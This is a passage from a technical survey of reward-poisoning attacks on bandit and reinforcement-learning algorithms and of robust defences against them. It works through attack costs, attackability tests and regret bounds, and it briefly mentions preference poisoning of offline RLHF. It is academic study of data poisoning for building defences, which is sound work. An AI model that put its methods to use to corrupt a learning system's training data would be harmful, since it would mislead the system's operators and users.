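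If the target's true mean equals the lowest possible reward, as with an article that nobody clicks on, the attacker has to raise the target's average as well as lower the rivals' averages. A rival whose records are all zeros still has the same average as the target, and it has a larger bonus unless it has about as many records as the target. Lowering the rivals alone would therefore take nearly as many fake records for each rival as there are rounds.

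Write R for the width of the reward range and ρ for the height above the lowest reward at which he wants to keep the target's average. The two parts of the attack pull in opposite directions:

- **Promoting the target.** By the end of the run, the target has about T honest records at the lowest reward. To keep its average ρ higher, the attacker has to add about Tρ/R records with the highest reward.
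- **Suppressing the rivals.** Each rival's average is at best the lowest reward, so its bonus, 3σ√(log T / n), has to stay below ρ. This takes about 9σ² log T / ρ² records for each of the K − 1 rivals.

A higher ρ costs more in promotion and saves on suppression. With σ = 0.5, R = 1, three arms and a million rounds, the totals are:

| ρ | Fakes on the target | Fakes on both rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
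| 0.02 | 20,000 | 155,000 | 175,000 |
| 0.04 | 40,000 | 39,000 | 79,000 |
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 0.06 | 60,000 | 17,000 | 77,000 |
| 0.10 | 100,000 | 6,000 | 106,000 |

Raising ρ by 1% adds 1% to the target's fakes and removes about 2% of the rivals' fakes. At the minimum these changes cancel, so the target must receive twice as many fakes as all the rivals together. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives ρ³ = 18Rσ²(K − 1) log T / T, and the total becomes

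3 × (9σ²(K − 1)T² log T / 4R²)^(1/3),

which is of order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3). In the example this is 7.5% of all records. Over a billion rounds it would be about 0.9%.

Zeng and colleagues prove that no attack can do better than this in the long run if it must make UCB pull the target in every round. Their proof uses the last round, where UCB pulls the target only if no rival's bonus exceeds the target's index. That index can't be much higher than what the promotion still adds after T honest records. Together, these constraints set a lower limit on (fakes on the target)² × (fakes on the rivals). For a given total, this product is largest when the target gets two thirds of the fakes, so an attack that comes close to the smallest total must use nearly that split. If the attacker can tolerate some rival pulls, the target's share may differ from two thirds, but it can't shrink to zero.

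If the target's mean is clearly above ρ, the attacker doesn't need to promote it. For article C, with a click rate of 0.2, adding about 780 zeros for each rival would be enough, or about 1,550 in total. But his construction can use C's mean only if he can confirm it from the genuine log, and he would need about 1,800 genuine displays of C to be sure that its rate exceeds 0.05. With fewer, he has to treat C as nearly worthless and add up to 75,000 records, almost fifty times as many.

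The attacker also depends heavily on knowing T. Suppose again that nobody clicks on the target, which has about 50,000 fake records of its own. If the run continued past a million rounds, zeros from real visitors would keep lowering the target's average. By a rough calculation, UCB would return to a rival around round 1,150,000. If visitors do click on that rival, each click would raise its index, so UCB would keep pulling it and the attack would soon fail.

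Against Thompson sampling with variance 1/N, the split is also 2:1, because the spread of the draws shrinks with the count in the same way as UCB's bonus. The formula gives about 96,000 fakes in the example. For ε-greedy the split is 1:1. Because ε-greedy has no bonus, the attacker only has to outweigh the honest rewards from random pulls, and the number of zeros needed scales as 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ². If the attacker writes the whole log and εₜ = K/t, he needs about 14,000 fakes. With unlimited changes over long runs, attacking ε-greedy takes more corruption than attacking UCB, but here it takes about a fifth as many fakes as UCB.

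### The MovieLens test and the observation-free attack

In their test on UCB, Zeng and colleagues counted MovieLens ratings of four stars or more as 1 and all others as 0. The target film was *Glitter*, with 11 positive ratings out of 669, or 1.6%. The competing films were those with the most ratings, and the genuine log contained five records for each film. In every repeat, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after deployment. With ten films and a million rounds, the formula gives about 124,000 fakes, or an eighth of all records. The measured totals approached the formula's value as T grew, and the target's share approached two thirds.

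For comparison, another attacker could intervene in every round and reported a reward of 0 whenever UCB pulled a rival film. Although this attacker had far more access, UCB still pulled rivals in nearly half of the million rounds. This fits the theory, since the attacker never raises the target's rewards, and the target's mean of 0.016 is hard to distinguish from the rivals' apparent mean of 0, so UCB keeps exploring.

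The observation-free attack of Xu and colleagues, which zeroes every arm's rewards at the start, has the same weakness, because the number of rounds it alters grows without limit as the target's mean approaches the lowest reward. In their MovieLens comparison, Zeng and colleagues left out the cases where it would have needed at least T rounds, and in the hardest remaining cases it failed to make UCB pull the target in every round. When the target's mean is well above the minimum, the warm-start attack has no such advantage, because the size of both attacks grows as log T. Xu and colleagues also let their attacker overwrite genuine rewards, which the warm-start attacker cannot do.

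Zeng and colleagues say their result explains why real manipulators promote their own products instead of attacking competitors. They cite research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews. The proof supports this explanation only for targets whose average reward is close to the lowest possible. An advertisement that 1% of visitors click on qualifies, but a product with an honest average of three stars doesn't. The proof also assumes a few genuine records per arm and a learner that trusts all of them. A large genuine log would be harder to outweigh, but it would also reduce UCB's uncertainty about the rivals.

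### Changing the action, the context or the reward model

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) sorts attacks on linear contextual bandits by whether the attacker falsifies the reward, the context or the action.

An attacker on actions swaps the arm the learner chose for another, and the learner credits the reward to the arm it chose. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, measure the attack by the number of swaps. An attacker who knows the true means can replace every non-target arm with the worst arm. This works against any learner with logarithmic regret, and the attacker needs to know nothing else about the learner. An attacker who doesn't know the means swaps in the arm with the smallest lower confidence bound, which is almost always the worst arm after a while. Liu and Lai prove that this makes UCB pull the target in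 all but order log T rounds, with order log T swaps. Their proof uses UCB's formula, although the attacker only tracks rewards. The target can't be the worst arm, because swaps can't make another arm look worse than that. Liu and Lai also prove that when the target is the worst arm, any attack with order log T swaps leaves at least order T^α pulls of other arms, for any α below 9/(64K), where K is the number of arms. With ten arms, α is below 0.015, so the theorem doesn't rule out a successful attack that leaves √T such pulls.

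A context attack falsifies the features that the learner sees before it chooses an arm. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) presents AdvBandit, an attack on learners that use a neural network to predict rewards from features. The attacker sees the true features and the chosen arms, but not the rewards or the network's parameters. It fits its own model to the learner's past choices, assuming that the learner adds an uncertainty bonus as UCB does, and computes small changes to the features that would mislead this model. It also runs its own bandit algorithm to weigh misleading the learner against avoiding detection. On Yelp review data, 78.8% of attacks succeeded against a standard neural UCB learner, 66.0% against neural Thompson sampling and 53.4% against a learner designed to resist corruption. The attacker targets the arm that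 looks worst in each round, so it aims for high regret instead of promoting one favoured arm. The theory is less convincing than the experiments. Telikani and Gandomi define an "attackability margin" as the reward gap minus a multiple of the allowed change, and read a positive margin as a sign that the attacker can close the gap. But a larger allowed change reduces the margin, so the formula makes a more powerful attacker appear less able to close the gap.

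An attacker who changes the reward model, which scores the arms, may corrupt every reward computed from it. According to Zeng and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Baghshah, 2026) studies this attack on a learner that trains on stored data and has no online interaction afterwards. The learner therefore receives no honest feedback that could dilute the attack, and such feedback is the main reason for the T^(2/3) cost of warm-start poisoning. Telikani and Gandomi list an earlier version of the same work among attacks on context. Neither description specifies how much the attacker must know about the learner.

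## When does even a fully informed attacker fail?

An attacker who knows every arm's true mean can still fail if the arms' rewards are linked. When the arms are independent, the attacker can make any target look best by lowering the other arms' rewards. In a linear bandit, however, the rewards of one arm also carry information about the others. A successful attack makes the learner pull the target in nearly every round, so the attacker can keep the total corruption small only by leaving the target's rewards almost unchanged. Those nearly unaltered rewards may be enough to show that another arm is better.

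### The linear bandit

In a linear bandit, an arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in its feature vector x. The learner knows the features but not the weights, which form a parameter vector θ shared by all arms. For example, a news site might score each article for how much local news and sport it contains, and learn the weights of the two scores from readers' behaviour.

LinUCB, the standard learner for this problem, estimates θ by regularised least squares from all the rewards so far, whichever arm they came from. It then pulls the arm with the highest index

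x·θ̂ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x),

where θ̂ is the estimate, α grows slowly with time, and A is the sum of xxᵀ over all past pulls plus a regularisation term λI. The square root plays the part of UCB's bonus. It is large for arms whose features point in a direction that the learner has seldom tried. LinUCB's regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

### Two arms that defeat the attacker

Suppose the target has features (0.5, 0), its rival has features (1, 0), and the first parameter is 1, so their mean rewards are 0.5 and 1. If the attacker leaves the target's rewards alone, the learner uses their average of 0.5 to estimate the first parameter as 0.5/0.5 = 1, and concludes that the rival's mean reward is 1 without having to pull it.

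False rewards for the rival hardly change this. Suppose the learner has pulled the target 10,000 times and the rival 100 times, and the attacker has reported 0 for every pull of the rival. Least squares gives

(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 100 × 1 × 0) / (10,000 × 0.5² + 100 × 1²) = 2,500/2,600 = 0.96,

so the rival still looks worth 0.96 and the target 0.48.

The attack is even harder against LinUCB. The rival's features are twice the target's, which doubles both parts of its index, so the rival's index is always twice the target's. LinUCB therefore pulls the target only while both indices are negative. To keep them negative for a million rounds, the attacker has to cancel 0.25 in the sum above for every pull of the target, which takes total changes of at least about 250,000. A single huge false reward at the start would not reduce this total, because the target's unaltered rewards would offset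 it at the same rate.

The attacker succeeds if the rival arm instead has features (0, 1) and the second parameter is 0.8. This arm is also better than the target, but the attacker can subtract 0.4 from each of its rewards, which makes the second parameter look like 0.4. The target's rewards don't depend on the second parameter, so they are consistent with this false value, and the learner settles on the target. If the site offers all three arms, the attacker can still make (0, 1) look worse than the target, but the learner will settle on (1, 0).

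### What "attackable" means

*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) turns this into a general test. The paper calls a linear bandit attackable with respect to a target arm if, for every learner with sublinear regret, some attack succeeds with high probability once the run is long enough.

A problem is therefore unattackable if at least one learner with sublinear regret resists every attack with small total corruption, though other such learners may not. For example, if the site ran ordinary UCB on the arms (0.5, 0) and (1, 0) and ignored their features, the attacks on UCB would still work, because UCB estimates each arm separately and would not relate the rival's false rewards to the target's true ones.

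### The geometric test

Split the true parameter vector into two parts. The part that lies along the target's features, θ∥, determines the target's mean, and the target's honest rewards reveal it. The part at right angles to the target's features has no effect on the target's rewards, so the attacker can replace it with any θ⊥ he likes. His problem is to choose θ⊥ so that ε is as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

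- (target's mean) ≥ ε + x·(θ∥ + θ⊥) for the features x of every other arm;
- θ⊥ is at right angles to the target's features;
- the vector θ∥ + θ⊥ has length at most 1.

The number ε is the margin by which the target beats its best rival in the falsified problem. Wang and colleagues prove that the original bandit problem is attackable if and only if the largest possible margin, ε*, is positive. Finding ε* is a convex optimisation problem, so standard software can solve it.

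Their main example shows that two rivals can protect each other. The target is (0, 1), the rivals are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and both parameters are 1. The target's rewards fix the second parameter at 1, and the attacker can choose the first:

| First parameter shown to the learner | Target (0, 1) | Rival (1, 2) | Rival (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

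The two rivals' apparent rewards always add up to 4, so at least one rival appears to be worth 2 or more. The attacker would succeed if only one of the rivals were present.

This suggests that, if the target's mean is positive and the limit on length does not matter, the attacker fails exactly when some weighted average of the rivals' features points in the same direction as the target's and is at least as long. Here the midpoint of the two rivals is (0, 2), twice the target. In the earlier example the rival itself was twice the target. The condition depends on the true parameters only through the sign of the target's mean, so knowing them completely cannot help the attacker.

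To prove that a positive margin is necessary, Wang and colleagues suppose that a cheap attack on LinUCB succeeds and derive a contradiction:

1. The learner has pulled the target almost T times and the attacker has changed little, so the learner's estimate of θ∥ is nearly correct.
2. Whenever LinUCB pulls the target, the target's index is the highest.
3. The target's bonus is smaller than its rivals' in a long run, because the learner has pulled them far less often.
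4. The target's estimated reward must therefore exceed every rival's. The learner's own estimate then solves the attacker's problem with a positive margin, which contradicts the assumption that none exists.

If ε* is exactly 0, the third step has to yield a strict advantage, and the proof assumes that the attacker's average change per round shrinks faster than the rivals' bonuses. A total change of T^0.9, which is still sublinear in T, could break that assumption.

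The limit on length keeps the falsified rewards on the same scale as the true ones, and the proof uses a version of LinUCB with enough regularisation to keep its estimate shorter than 1. Wang and colleagues also derive the familiar result that every target is attackable when arms are independent, but their derivation ignores this limit. With two independent arms and a target whose mean is −0.8, the limit acts like a minimum allowed reward, so the attacker could lower the rival's mean no further than −0.6 and would fail by their own test.

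### Attacking with and without the parameters

An attacker who knows θ, whom Wang and colleagues also call an oracle attacker, solves the optimisation once before the run. Whenever the learner pulls a rival, he replaces its reward with the one that θ∥ + θ⊥ would produce, plus some noise. He leaves the target's rewards unchanged. The target then looks best by a margin of ε*, and the attack works on every learner with sublinear regret, for the same reason as the oracle attack on independent arms. For LinUCB, the total corruption is of order √T/ε*, up to logarithmic factors.

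Without θ, the attacker has to learn the target's mean, and the learner may not pull the target often enough for that. The two-stage attack makes it do so:

1. The attacker finds the parameter vector θ₀ under which the target beats all other arms by the widest margin. If the target can't be best under any parameters, he gives up.
2. For the first T₁ rounds he reports rewards generated by θ₀ for every arm, including the target. The learner pulls the target most of the time, and the attacker records its true rewards.
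3. He estimates the target's mean, runs the geometric test with it, and gives up if the margin isn't positive.
4. For the rest of the run he proceeds like the oracle attacker, using his estimate.

The target's false rewards from the first stage would contradict its honest ones in the second, so the attacker makes a single correction the next time the learner pulls the target. For example, if the first stage lasted 1,000 rounds, the learner pulled the target in nearly all of them, and the attacker reported a mean of 0.9 when the truth was 0.3, the correction is about 1,000 × (0.3 − 0.9) = −600, applied to one reward. This works on LinUCB because least squares depends only on the sum of an arm's rewards, but anyone looking at the log would notice it.

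A longer first stage gives a better estimate, but it also leaves more false data about the rivals that is inconsistent with the second stage. For LinUCB, the best first-stage length is T₁ = √T rounds, which makes both the total change to the rewards and the number of rival pulls of order T^(3/4). Wang and colleagues also attack a robust algorithm from Bogunovic and colleagues, which penalises a long first stage more heavily. The attacker therefore shortens the stage to T^(2/5) rounds, and the total change is of order T^(4/5). This does not contradict the algorithm's guarantee, which only covers total changes of smaller order than √T.

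Knowing θ therefore helps the attacker, though it can't make an impossible attack succeed. The oracle attack works on any good learner, while the two-stage attack needs T₁ fitted to the particular algorithm. Wang and colleagues leave open whether one attack without θ could work on every good learner, and what the lowest possible attack cost is. They also note that a learner that looks for changes in its rewards could detect the switch between stages.

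An attacker could avoid the switch by using the right falsification from the first round, but the range of values that work may be very narrow. For example, if the target is (0, 1) with mean μ and the rivals are (1, 2) and (−0.9, 0), the false first parameter has to lie between −1.11μ and −μ. An attacker who overestimates μ by more than about 11% will choose a value outside that range.

### Simulations of the linear attack

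Wang and colleagues drew 30 random arms with ten features each, and redrew them until the problem was attackable. In runs of 10,000 rounds, averaged over ten repetitions, both the oracle attack and the two-stage attack made LinUCB and the robust algorithm pull the target in most rounds. The two-stage attack required a larger total change to the rewards, mainly because it changes nearly every reward in the first stage. Attacking the robust algorithm also required larger total changes, and it pulled the target less often. None of these simulations included an unattackable problem, so they test only the half of the theorem about when attacks work.

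In another test, the attacker had to recognise an attackable problem with a margin of only 0.005. He almost never gave up wrongly once the first stage was longer than 50 rounds. The tiny margin makes this sound harder than it was, because the answer depends mostly on whether the target's mean is positive, and it was 0.5. (The paper gives one of the three arms as (−2, 0), for which ε* is negative. With (−1, 0) it is 0.0045, so that is probably the arm they used.)

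### From bandits to decision processes

A Markov decision process is a bandit with states, where each action earns a reward and also affects the learner's next state. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies the linear version, where rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are linear in the features of the state and action. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each. The attacker changes rewards to get the learner to follow a target policy, which assigns an action to every state.

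Their theorem has the same form as the one for bandits. The attacker looks for false reward parameters of limited length that leave the rewards of the target policy's own actions unchanged. In every state that the target policy visits, its action must beat every other action by at least ε, counting the expected rewards for the rest of the episode. An attack that changes the rewards only slightly in total exists against every good learner if and only if the largest possible ε is positive. When H = 1, this is the test for linear bandits.

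With more steps and states, the attacker can make an action unattractive by lowering the rewards that come after it, as long as the target policy never collects those rewards. But the target policy may also visit many states, and its uncorrupted rewards in each of them give more information about the parameters. If the features of the target policy's actions at some step span the whole feature space, the attacker can't falsify anything at that step.

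Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove this for a white-box attacker, by which they mean an attacker who knows the features, the true reward parameters and the probabilities of moving between states. This is an oracle attacker with added knowledge of the transitions, and the attack doesn't require knowledge of the learner's algorithm. LSVI-UCB, the counterpart of LinUCB for decision processes, resists this attacker when ε* is negative. The researchers call it the standard version, but their proof increases its regularisation with √t, while the original keeps it constant. For ε* = 0, the argument covers only attacks of the kind that the optimisation describes.

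The result for an attacker who doesn't know the environment is much weaker. It gives an attack cost of order T^(3/4), as for LinUCB, but applies only to a particular type of learner and only if both stages of the attack succeed. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that if the procedure classifies a problem as unattackable, this means only that their construction found no attack with the available data.

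The paper tests the theory on three simulated control tasks, including a two-legged running robot. Because these tasks aren't linear, a neural network was trained to find features that make them approximately linear. For each task, the experiment used 100 versions that the test labelled vulnerable and 100 that it labelled robust. The attack made the learner adopt the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable versions and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. Because the training is random, the same task came out as vulnerable in some runs and robust in others. The label therefore depends on the learned features as well as the task, and the paper notes that it may guarantee nothing about the original, non-linear environment.

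### An unpromotable target doesn't keep regret low

Each of these theorems concerns a single target arm. In the example with all three arms, no attack with little total corruption can promote (0.5, 0) against LinUCB, but the attacker can target (0, 1) instead. The true rewards of that arm determine the second parameter, 0.8, but give no information about the first, so the attacker can report rewards of 0 for the other two arms. The learner then settles on an arm worth 0.8 when the best is worth 1, and loses about 200,000 in reward over a million rounds.

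Proving that the learner's regret is safe from attack requires ruling out every inferior target, as well as attacks without a fixed target. This is possible on some problems. For example, when the only arms are (0.5, 0) and (1, 0), LinUCB pulls the inferior arm only while the attacker's changes outweigh the unaltered rewards, so its regret stays roughly proportional to the total size of those changes.

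No learner can have this protection on every problem. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if a learner keeps its regret over T rounds below some bound R, no larger than T/16, when nobody interferes, then an attacker with a budget of 2R can cause regret proportional to T on some problem with two arms and two features. For example, if a learner guarantees a regret of at most 5,000 over a million rounds without interference, an attacker can defeat it on some problem with changes totalling 10,000.

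## How much can a learner guarantee against each kind of attacker?

In 2018 Lykouris and colleagues proved that a bandit algorithm can withstand corrupted rewards without knowing the amount of corruption in advance. In 2019 Liu and Shroff concluded from an attack they designed that no "robust and good" bandit algorithm can withstand online poisoning. Both results can be right because they concern different attackers and measure the amount of corruption differently.

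Liu and Shroff's attacker sees which arm the learner pulls before acting, and uses budget only on the pulls he alters. The attacker in Lykouris and colleagues' model must commit before seeing the arm, so the same attack would require a budget proportional to T, the number of rounds. Their theorem gives no useful guarantee against a budget of that size.

Liu and Shroff's result doesn't rule out every defence. It applies to good algorithms, which they define as those with regret of order log T, and it assumes an attacker with an unlimited budget. A learner can withstand an action-aware attacker with a limited budget if it accepts regret above order log T when nobody attacks.

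### What it costs to survive an action-aware attacker

Suppose a learner guarantees an expected regret of at most R over T rounds on every bandit problem when nobody interferes. Arms A and B have means 0.9 and 0.5, and an oracle attacker lowers A's observed mean by 0.8, to 0.1. If the rewards are clicks, the attacker does this by deleting eight out of every nine clicks on A. B now looks better than A by 0.4.

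As in the earlier proof for the oracle attack, the learner's guarantee also holds for this false problem, so it pulls A at most R/0.4 = 2.5R times on average, and the attacker uses at most 2R of its budget on average. The attacker needs more than twice that amount, 4R, in at most half of all runs. A budget of 4R therefore lasts to the end at least half the time, and in those runs the learner loses 0.4 per round in all but about 5R rounds.

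If R is small compared with T, a budget of 4R is enough to cause linear regret. So a learner that avoids linear regret under every attack with a budget of C must have a regret of more than C/4 on the harmless problem, where A really has a mean of 0.1. For a budget of 10,000, that is a regret of more than 2,500. UCB's regret on that problem is at most about 310 in a million rounds.

Wang and colleagues, in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, state the general rule that an attack budget proportional to the learner's regret without an attack is enough to make its regret linear. They adapt the rule from Zuo and from work on linear contextual bandits, and Bogunovic and colleagues proved the version for linear bandits described earlier. A learner with logarithmic regret can therefore withstand only budgets of order log T, which is essentially Liu and Shroff's conclusion. The argument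 requires an attacker who uses budget only when the learner pulls A. If he has to choose the corruption before seeing the learner's action, the same corruption uses 0.8 units of budget in every round, and the limit no longer applies.

### Defences against attackers who commit first

Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, the learner that lost 400,000 in an earlier example after only 400 units of corruption. Their first repair assumes that the learner knows C. After n pulls of an arm, a total corruption of C can shift the arm's average by at most C/n, so the learner widens its confidence interval by that amount. The radius becomes

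√(log(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n,

and with probability at least 1 − δ the learner never discards the best arm.

In the earlier example, with δ = 0.01 and C = 400, the learner needs about 3,300 pulls of each arm to discard B on honest data, and it loses about 1,300 in reward. Without the extra term, it needs about 500 pulls of each arm and loses about 200. If the attacker uses all 400 to lower A's rewards, the learner discards B after about 4,500 pulls of each arm and loses about 1,800.

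The extra width increases the learner's regret even if no attack comes. To avoid this, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the elimination algorithm. In each round, the slow copy chooses the arm with probability 1/C, and the fast copy chooses it otherwise. An attacker who commits before the copy is drawn can't target the slow copy, so on average at most one unit of his corruption reaches it, and its intervals need only a little extra width. When the slow copy discards an arm, the fast copy must discard it too. Without corruption, the fast copy quickly discards the worse arms and the regret stays logarithmic. Under attack, the fast copy may keep pulling a wrong arm until the slow copy discards it. The slow copy chooses in only one round in C, and this delay multiplies the regret by C.

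If the learner doesn't know C, it runs about log₂ T copies, or layers, and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). The first layer with 2^ℓ at least as large as C can be trusted to correct the faster ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

the sum over inferior arms of (KC log(KT/δ) + log T) × log(KT/δ) / Δᵢ.

In the example with C = 400, the trustworthy layer runs once in 512 rounds. It needs about 800 pulls of each arm to discard B, which takes about 800,000 rounds. Faster layers would probably discard B sooner, but the proof doesn't assume this. Lykouris and colleagues measure regret in the altered rewards and add that the same guarantee holds for the true rewards.

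Some loss of order C, measured in true rewards, is unavoidable. If two arms differ by 1 and the attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess and loses C/2. The best possible bound therefore has an additive term of order C.

**BARBAR**, the algorithm in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, achieves this up to a factor of K. The name stands for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse", because the learner never discards an arm for good. It works in epochs that grow roughly fourfold each time:

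1. At the start of an epoch, it estimates each arm's gap from the rewards of the previous epoch alone.
2. During the epoch, it draws arms at random, and the expected number of pulls of an arm is proportional to 1/(estimated gap)². It caps this number so that an arm with a tiny estimated gap doesn't take over too early.

Suppose the attacker spends Cₘ in an epoch of Nₘ rounds. By the dilution bound given earlier, he shifts the averages by at most about 2Cₘ/Nₘ, apart from noise. The next epoch may be up to 4K times as long, so the mistake can cost the learner an amount of order KCₘ there. After that, fresh rewards replace the spoiled ones, and an attacker who wants to keep up the lie has to spend several times as much in every epoch. The total regret, in true means, is of order

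KC + the sum over inferior arms of log T × log(K log T / δ) / Δᵢ.

Under this bound, a corruption of up to √(T/K) adds almost no regret on a hard problem with K arms and gaps of √(K/T). For ten arms and a million rounds, that is a corruption of about 316. But the constants are large enough that, with two arms and δ = 0.01, the first epoch pulls each arm about 10,600 times.

### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, designed a single algorithm for stochastic and adversarial bandits that also handles everything in between. It works with losses, which are 1 minus the reward. When it pulls an arm that had probability w and sees a loss ℓ, it adds ℓ/w to that arm's running total, which makes up for the rounds in which it didn't pull the arm. In the basic version, it then pulls arm i in round t with probability

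4 / (η(Lᵢ − x))², with η = 2/√t,

where Lᵢ is the arm's total and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In an honest stochastic problem, arm i falls behind the best arm by Δᵢ per round, so its probability is about 1/(Δᵢ²t). Over T rounds this gives roughly log T / Δᵢ² pulls, the same order as UCB.

The proof uses two bounds on the regret, which *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) gives for a general class of algorithms. Reg is the expected regret in the altered rewards, and wᵢ is the probability of pulling inferior arm i in round t.

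- Whatever the attacker does, Reg is at most b times the sum of √(wᵢ/t) over all rounds and inferior arms, plus smaller terms. The constant b is 5/4 for Tsallis-INF.
- Reg is at least the sum of Δᵢwᵢ, minus 2C. Corruption can hide at most C of the loss on the arms the learner pulls and C of the advantage of the best arm.

Doubling the upper limit and subtracting the lower one gives

Reg ≤ 2C + the sum of (2b√(wᵢ/t) − Δᵢwᵢ), plus smaller terms.

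Each bracket is at most b²/(Δᵢt), whatever wᵢ is. Adding these up over T rounds gives 2C plus b² log T / Δᵢ for each inferior arm, so C is added and K doesn't multiply it. If we weight the two limits differently, the bound for large C improves to order

S + √(C × S), where S is the sum of log T / Δᵢ.

This √C dependence applies to regret measured in the altered rewards. Regret in the true rewards can be up to 2C higher, so the result is consistent with the unavoidable loss of order C. It is also consistent with the lower bound of Lykouris and colleagues for altered rewards, which holds with constant probability for the regret of a single run, while Zimmert and Seldin bound an average in which good runs can offset bad ones.

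With their explicit constants and 400 units of corruption, the regret in the earlier example is at most about 1,200 measured in altered rewards, and so at most 2,000 in true ones. The learner doesn't need to know C or T. The proof assumes a single best arm, although experiments suggest that this condition is unnecessary. Zimmert and Seldin also simulated problems in which the arms' mean losses fluctuate while the gaps between them stay fixed. Tsallis-INF had logarithmic regret on these problems, whereas UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret.

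Masoudian and Seldin tighten the bound by replacing log T in the corruption term with roughly log(T/C). This helps most when C is nearly proportional to T, but even then the bound improves by a factor of only about 2 over a million rounds. More recently, *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* proves a bound of order K log T / Δ + C/Δ for a simpler algorithm, where Δ is the smallest gap. That removes one logarithm from BARBAR's bound, but corruption now adds more regret when Δ is small.

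### Defences against attackers who see the arm

Random choices don't dilute the changes of an attacker who sees the arm, so the layered algorithm and BARBAR lose their protection against him.

Wang and colleagues show how much the learner can lose this way in a problem where one of K arms always gives a reward of ε and the others give 0. Whenever the learner pulls the good arm, the attacker reports 0, and his budget allows this C/ε times. The learner can't recognise the good arm until it has pulled it more than C/ε times. After (K/2) × C/ε rounds, at least half the arms have been pulled C/ε times or fewer, and the good arm may be one of them. The learner has then lost ε in almost every round, or about KC/2 in total.

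With ten arms, ε = 0.5 and a budget of 100, the attacker can hide the good arm for 200 pulls, and the learner loses at least 400 in the first 1,000 rounds. An attacker who had to choose the corruption before seeing each pull would need a budget of 500 to hide the arm for all 1,000 rounds.

**If the learner knows C**, the widened confidence intervals of Lykouris and colleagues work here too. A total change of C shifts an average of n rewards by at most C/n, whoever moves first. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret in true rewards is then of order

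(the sum over inferior arms of log T / Δᵢ) + KC.

In their proof, the learner discards arm i after about 64 log(2KT/δ)/Δᵢ² + 8C/Δᵢ pulls. Each pull loses Δᵢ, so the attack adds about 8C to the regret for each arm, regardless of the gap Δᵢ. The theorem of Lykouris and colleagues has C/Δᵢ instead, although they remark that the gap can be dropped. No algorithm can do much better, because the lower bound is of order KC.

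The learner incurs most of this extra regret even when nobody attacks. If it sets C below the attacker's actual budget, the guarantee no longer holds and the attacker may cause linear regret.

**If the learner doesn't know C**, Wang and colleagues have it work in phases that double in length, while the budget it guards against halves. Late in the run, then, it may be assuming a smaller budget than the attacker has, and may discard the best arm. Suppose this first becomes possible in a phase of L rounds:

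1. Each surviving arm gets at least L/K pulls in the phase, so a budget of C can shift its average by at most CK/L. The learner therefore loses the best arm only to one that is within about 2CK/L of it.
2. Since the assumed budget halves each time, at most about log₂ C phases remain, and they last about C × L rounds in total.
3. The mistake therefore costs at most about 2CK/L × CL, which is of order KC².

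The regret is of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithms, for K arms, T rounds and an attack budget of C. With two arms, a million rounds and a budget of 100, KC² is 20,000. If the learner knew the budget, this term would be KC, which is 200.

A learner with clean regret of order √T cannot avoid the C² term. An attacker with a budget C of order √T can make the learner's regret linear in T, so the guarantee must reach order T at that budget. More generally, if the clean regret is of order T^α, the term for C must be at least C^(1/α). If the clean regret grows only as a power of log T, no fixed power of C is enough.

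A learner can resist larger budgets by exploring more. Wang and colleagues run about log₂ T copies of a widened elimination algorithm, each of which assumes a different budget, and a second bandit algorithm learns which copy to trust. One version has an expected regret of order √(KC) × T^(2/3). For a fixed number of arms and ignoring logarithms, this is better than the phase-based bound once C exceeds T^(4/9), or about 460 in a million rounds, and it stays below order T until C reaches T^(2/3), or about 10,000. The phase-based bound is worthless from about 1,000 on. (A remark in the paper prints the bound with C instead of √C, but the thresholds it gives agree with the theorem.)

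Knowing C therefore matters much more when the attacker sees the arm. Against attackers who commit first, a learner that doesn't know C can keep its clean regret close to logarithmic and add only about C to it. Against action-aware attackers, such a learner has to choose in advance between low regret on honest data and resistance to large budgets. With known C, the difference between the two kinds of attacker is a factor of K. Wang and colleagues cite the BARBAR paper for the claim that corruption adds only order C when the attacker commits first. That paper's theorem has KC, but the Tsallis-INF analysis does support the claim.

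### Linear bandits and Thompson sampling

In Bogunovic and colleagues' work on linear bandits, the attacker sees the arm before acting, although robust bandit algorithms are often described as defences against attackers who commit first. Their algorithm discards arms in phases and uses wider confidence intervals to allow for corruption. The attack adds a regret term proportional to C when C is known and to C² when it is not. Wang and colleagues calculate that, for K independent arms, the version for unknown C has regret of order K√(KT) + K²C² in general, a factor of K worse in each term than their own bound.

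Bogunovic and colleagues also study a contextual problem in which the arms' features vary a lot from round to round. In this setting, corruption adds only a close-to-optimal additive term to the regret of a greedy learner, which always pulls the arm that looks best and isn't given C. This fits the earlier finding about unattackable linear bandits. When features vary enough, every arm's uncorrupted rewards provide information about all the parameters, so the attacker can't hide the true parameters by corrupting only a few pulls.

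Ding and colleagues drop the requirement of varied features. Their algorithm for linear contextual bandits has sublinear regret against an omniscient attacker without knowing the attacker's budget, provided that the budget isn't too large. It also handles attackers who falsify the features. Di and Gu claim nearly optimal regret for the harder two-adversary problem described earlier.

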